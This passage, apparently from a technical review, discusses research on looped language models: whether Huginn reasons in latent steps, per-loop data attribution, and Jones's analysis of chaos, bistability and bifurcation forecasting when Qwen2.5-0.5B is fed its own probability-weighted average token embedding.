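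These models all had at most about 26 million parameters, and the task has a known correct node at every step. Similar steps have been much harder to find in Huginn, a general language model with 3.5 billion parameters. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave it sums such as 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to answer immediately. If Huginn worked in two steps, 6 should rise up its list of likely tokens before 7 does. Instead, both rose in the first few loops, with the final answer ahead. The order reversed at around the sixth loop in most examples, and they left this reversal for later study.

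Their results also depended on how they read the state. They converted it into tokens either directly or by first passing it through Huginn's closing layers. After the last looped layer, the direct method gave unrelated words such as "friendships", while the other gave digits. After the first looped layer, it was the direct method that gave digits. This fits the finding that each layer settles at its own fixed point, since a method suited to one state may not suit another.

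Giving Huginn more loops did little to replace written reasoning. Without it, the model's GSM8K score rose from 3.11% with 4 loops to 4.93% with 32, and did not improve with more loops. When the model could write out its reasoning, it scored 24.87% under strict marking and 38.13% under more flexible marking.

This is limited evidence that Huginn doesn't reason in steps. Huginn got only 19% of the set the sums came from right, and only 67 of the correct sums were suitable for the analysis. Lu and colleagues also didn't train probes, which usually found the steps in Sesodia and colleagues' models. Direct readouts of those models tracked every step in only one model for each number of loops. Huginn was also trained with a randomly chosen number of loops each time, which may have discouraged a fixed schedule of steps.

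Adding up effects over all the loops can also hide them. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a training example affects a looped model's later predictions. The usual method gives one number per example, which is zero if the example helps by 3 units in an early loop and hurts by 3 in a late one. The paper's method gives a separate number for each loop, and these add up to the usual one. It traces influence to training data rather than to features, but an attribution graph that merged the loops could also lose the differences between them.

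### A model fed its own average token

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, fed a model an average of all its possible next tokens instead of one chosen token. He averaged the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) of all 151,936 tokens, weighting each by the probability the model gave that token. Some recent reasoning methods do something similar. To get a system he could analyse, he kept the prompt fixed and had each new average replace the previous one in the input instead of being added after it. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the small model he studied most, the whole state is then 896 numbers, and the same update repeats indefinitely.

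He varied the temperature T and the strength of a fixed steering vector, which he added to the residual stream. He made this vector by subtracting the model's average activity on eight ordinary sentences from its average activity on eight philosophical ones.

For this loop, the Jacobian is a product of three parts:

(1/T) × (covariance of the token embeddings) × (Jacobian of the network)

The covariance measures how much the embeddings vary under the model's current probabilities. It is large when several dissimilar tokens are all fairly likely. With two tokens, it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. This factor is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and falls to about 0.01 when one has 99% of the probability, much as the slope of an attention head becomes small when the head saturates.

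This explains why disturbances in the loop tend to shrink at both very high and very low temperatures. At a high enough temperature, 1/T is so small that every disturbance shrinks. At a very low temperature, a single token usually takes nearly all the probability, so the covariance is close to zero. Disturbances can grow at temperatures in between.

Jones tried 262,144 combinations of temperature and steering. The loop was chaotic by his test in about 30% of them, meaning that nearly identical states moved apart and he found no repeating cycle. Most of the others settled into repeating text. Chaos can be temporary, so he ran a random sample of 192 chaotic cases for 100,000 steps, and 143 had still not begun to repeat by the end.

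In a separate scan, random vectors of the same length produced at least as much chaos, so the steering vector's philosophical content wasn't the cause. Temperature alone was enough to produce chaos in 11 of the 14 standard-design models that he swept without steering. In the small model, the growth that steering adds comes mainly from competition between tokens.

The loop can also be bistable, meaning that it can settle into either of two stable behaviors depending on where it starts. At one setting, it produces paragraphs beginning "The existence" from one starting state and "is it is it" from another. At a nearby setting, Jones used a computer to prove that two such cycles exist and that both are stable.

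### Forecasting from the derivatives

The "is it" cycle disappears in a saddle-node bifurcation when the steering strength passes about 0.0628. Just beyond that, the loop still lingers where the cycle used to be, as the frog-egg extracts did near their threshold for mitosis. If u is the distance from the slowest point and ε the distance past the bifurcation, one trip round the old cycle gives

next u = u + aε + bu²

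Jones calculated a and b from the model's derivatives, without fitting them to any runs. At four distances past the bifurcation, the equation correctly predicted that the model would take exactly 144, 71, 34 and 14 trips to cross the slow region.

He had developed the explanation using this bifurcation, so he then tested it on four new ones in two rounds, writing down the forecasts for each round before running it. Forecasts from a smooth version of the equation were within one trip of the measured time in all 24 cases in the first round and 18 of 24 in the second. The six forecasts that missed were all for the same bifurcation and were 3 to 5% too long.

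The perfect first round is somewhat less impressive than it looks. Jones's main forecast for that round was the step-by-step version, which got 23 right, and he made the smooth version his main forecast only afterwards. Several of the crossings were also so short that it was easy for a forecast to be correct to within one trip. The results are still strong evidence that fixed-point methods can make accurate predictions about a full language model, at least in this artificial loop.

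### What a single step or the text can hide

In one of the cycles, which is eight steps long, every step stretches some disturbances, by factors of 1.2 to 21, yet all disturbances shrink over the full cycle. Looking at single steps would have given the wrong answer about whether disturbances die out. The same thing happens in a simpler update that turns (x, y) into (0.1y, 2x). A disturbance in x doubles in the first step as it moves to y. In the second step it moves back to x and shrinks to a tenth, so after two steps it is a fifth of its original size. An attribution graph of the first step would show only the doubling.

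The text can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a chaotic loop look settled to anyone reading it. On one series of settings, Jones found 182 chaotic cases. In 65 of them, the most likely token followed a perfect cycle for all 2,000 steps, although the probabilities never repeated.

Chaos also made the results hard to reproduce. Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations introduced tiny rounding differences, which changed the text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 periodic ones. Even a complete account of one forward pass would not predict a long run of a chaotic loop, because the prediction would require knowing the starting state to an unrealistic number of digits.

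These results don't show that ordinary text generation is chaotic. An ordinary model keeps its earlier tokens and feeds back one chosen token at a time, whereas Jones's loop keeps only a single average. His detailed analysis covers mainly one small model, and he tested no safety property. Huginn, which loops its layers, is a different system again. Jones found settling and some oscillation in it but no chaos, which agrees with the findings of Blayney and colleagues.

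He did check whether chaos in the artificial loop correlates with worse answers in normal use. On 4,000 multiplication problems, a larger model was 7.1 percentage points less accurate when the prompt made the artificial loop chaotic. The gap disappeared after he controlled for the problems' difficulty.
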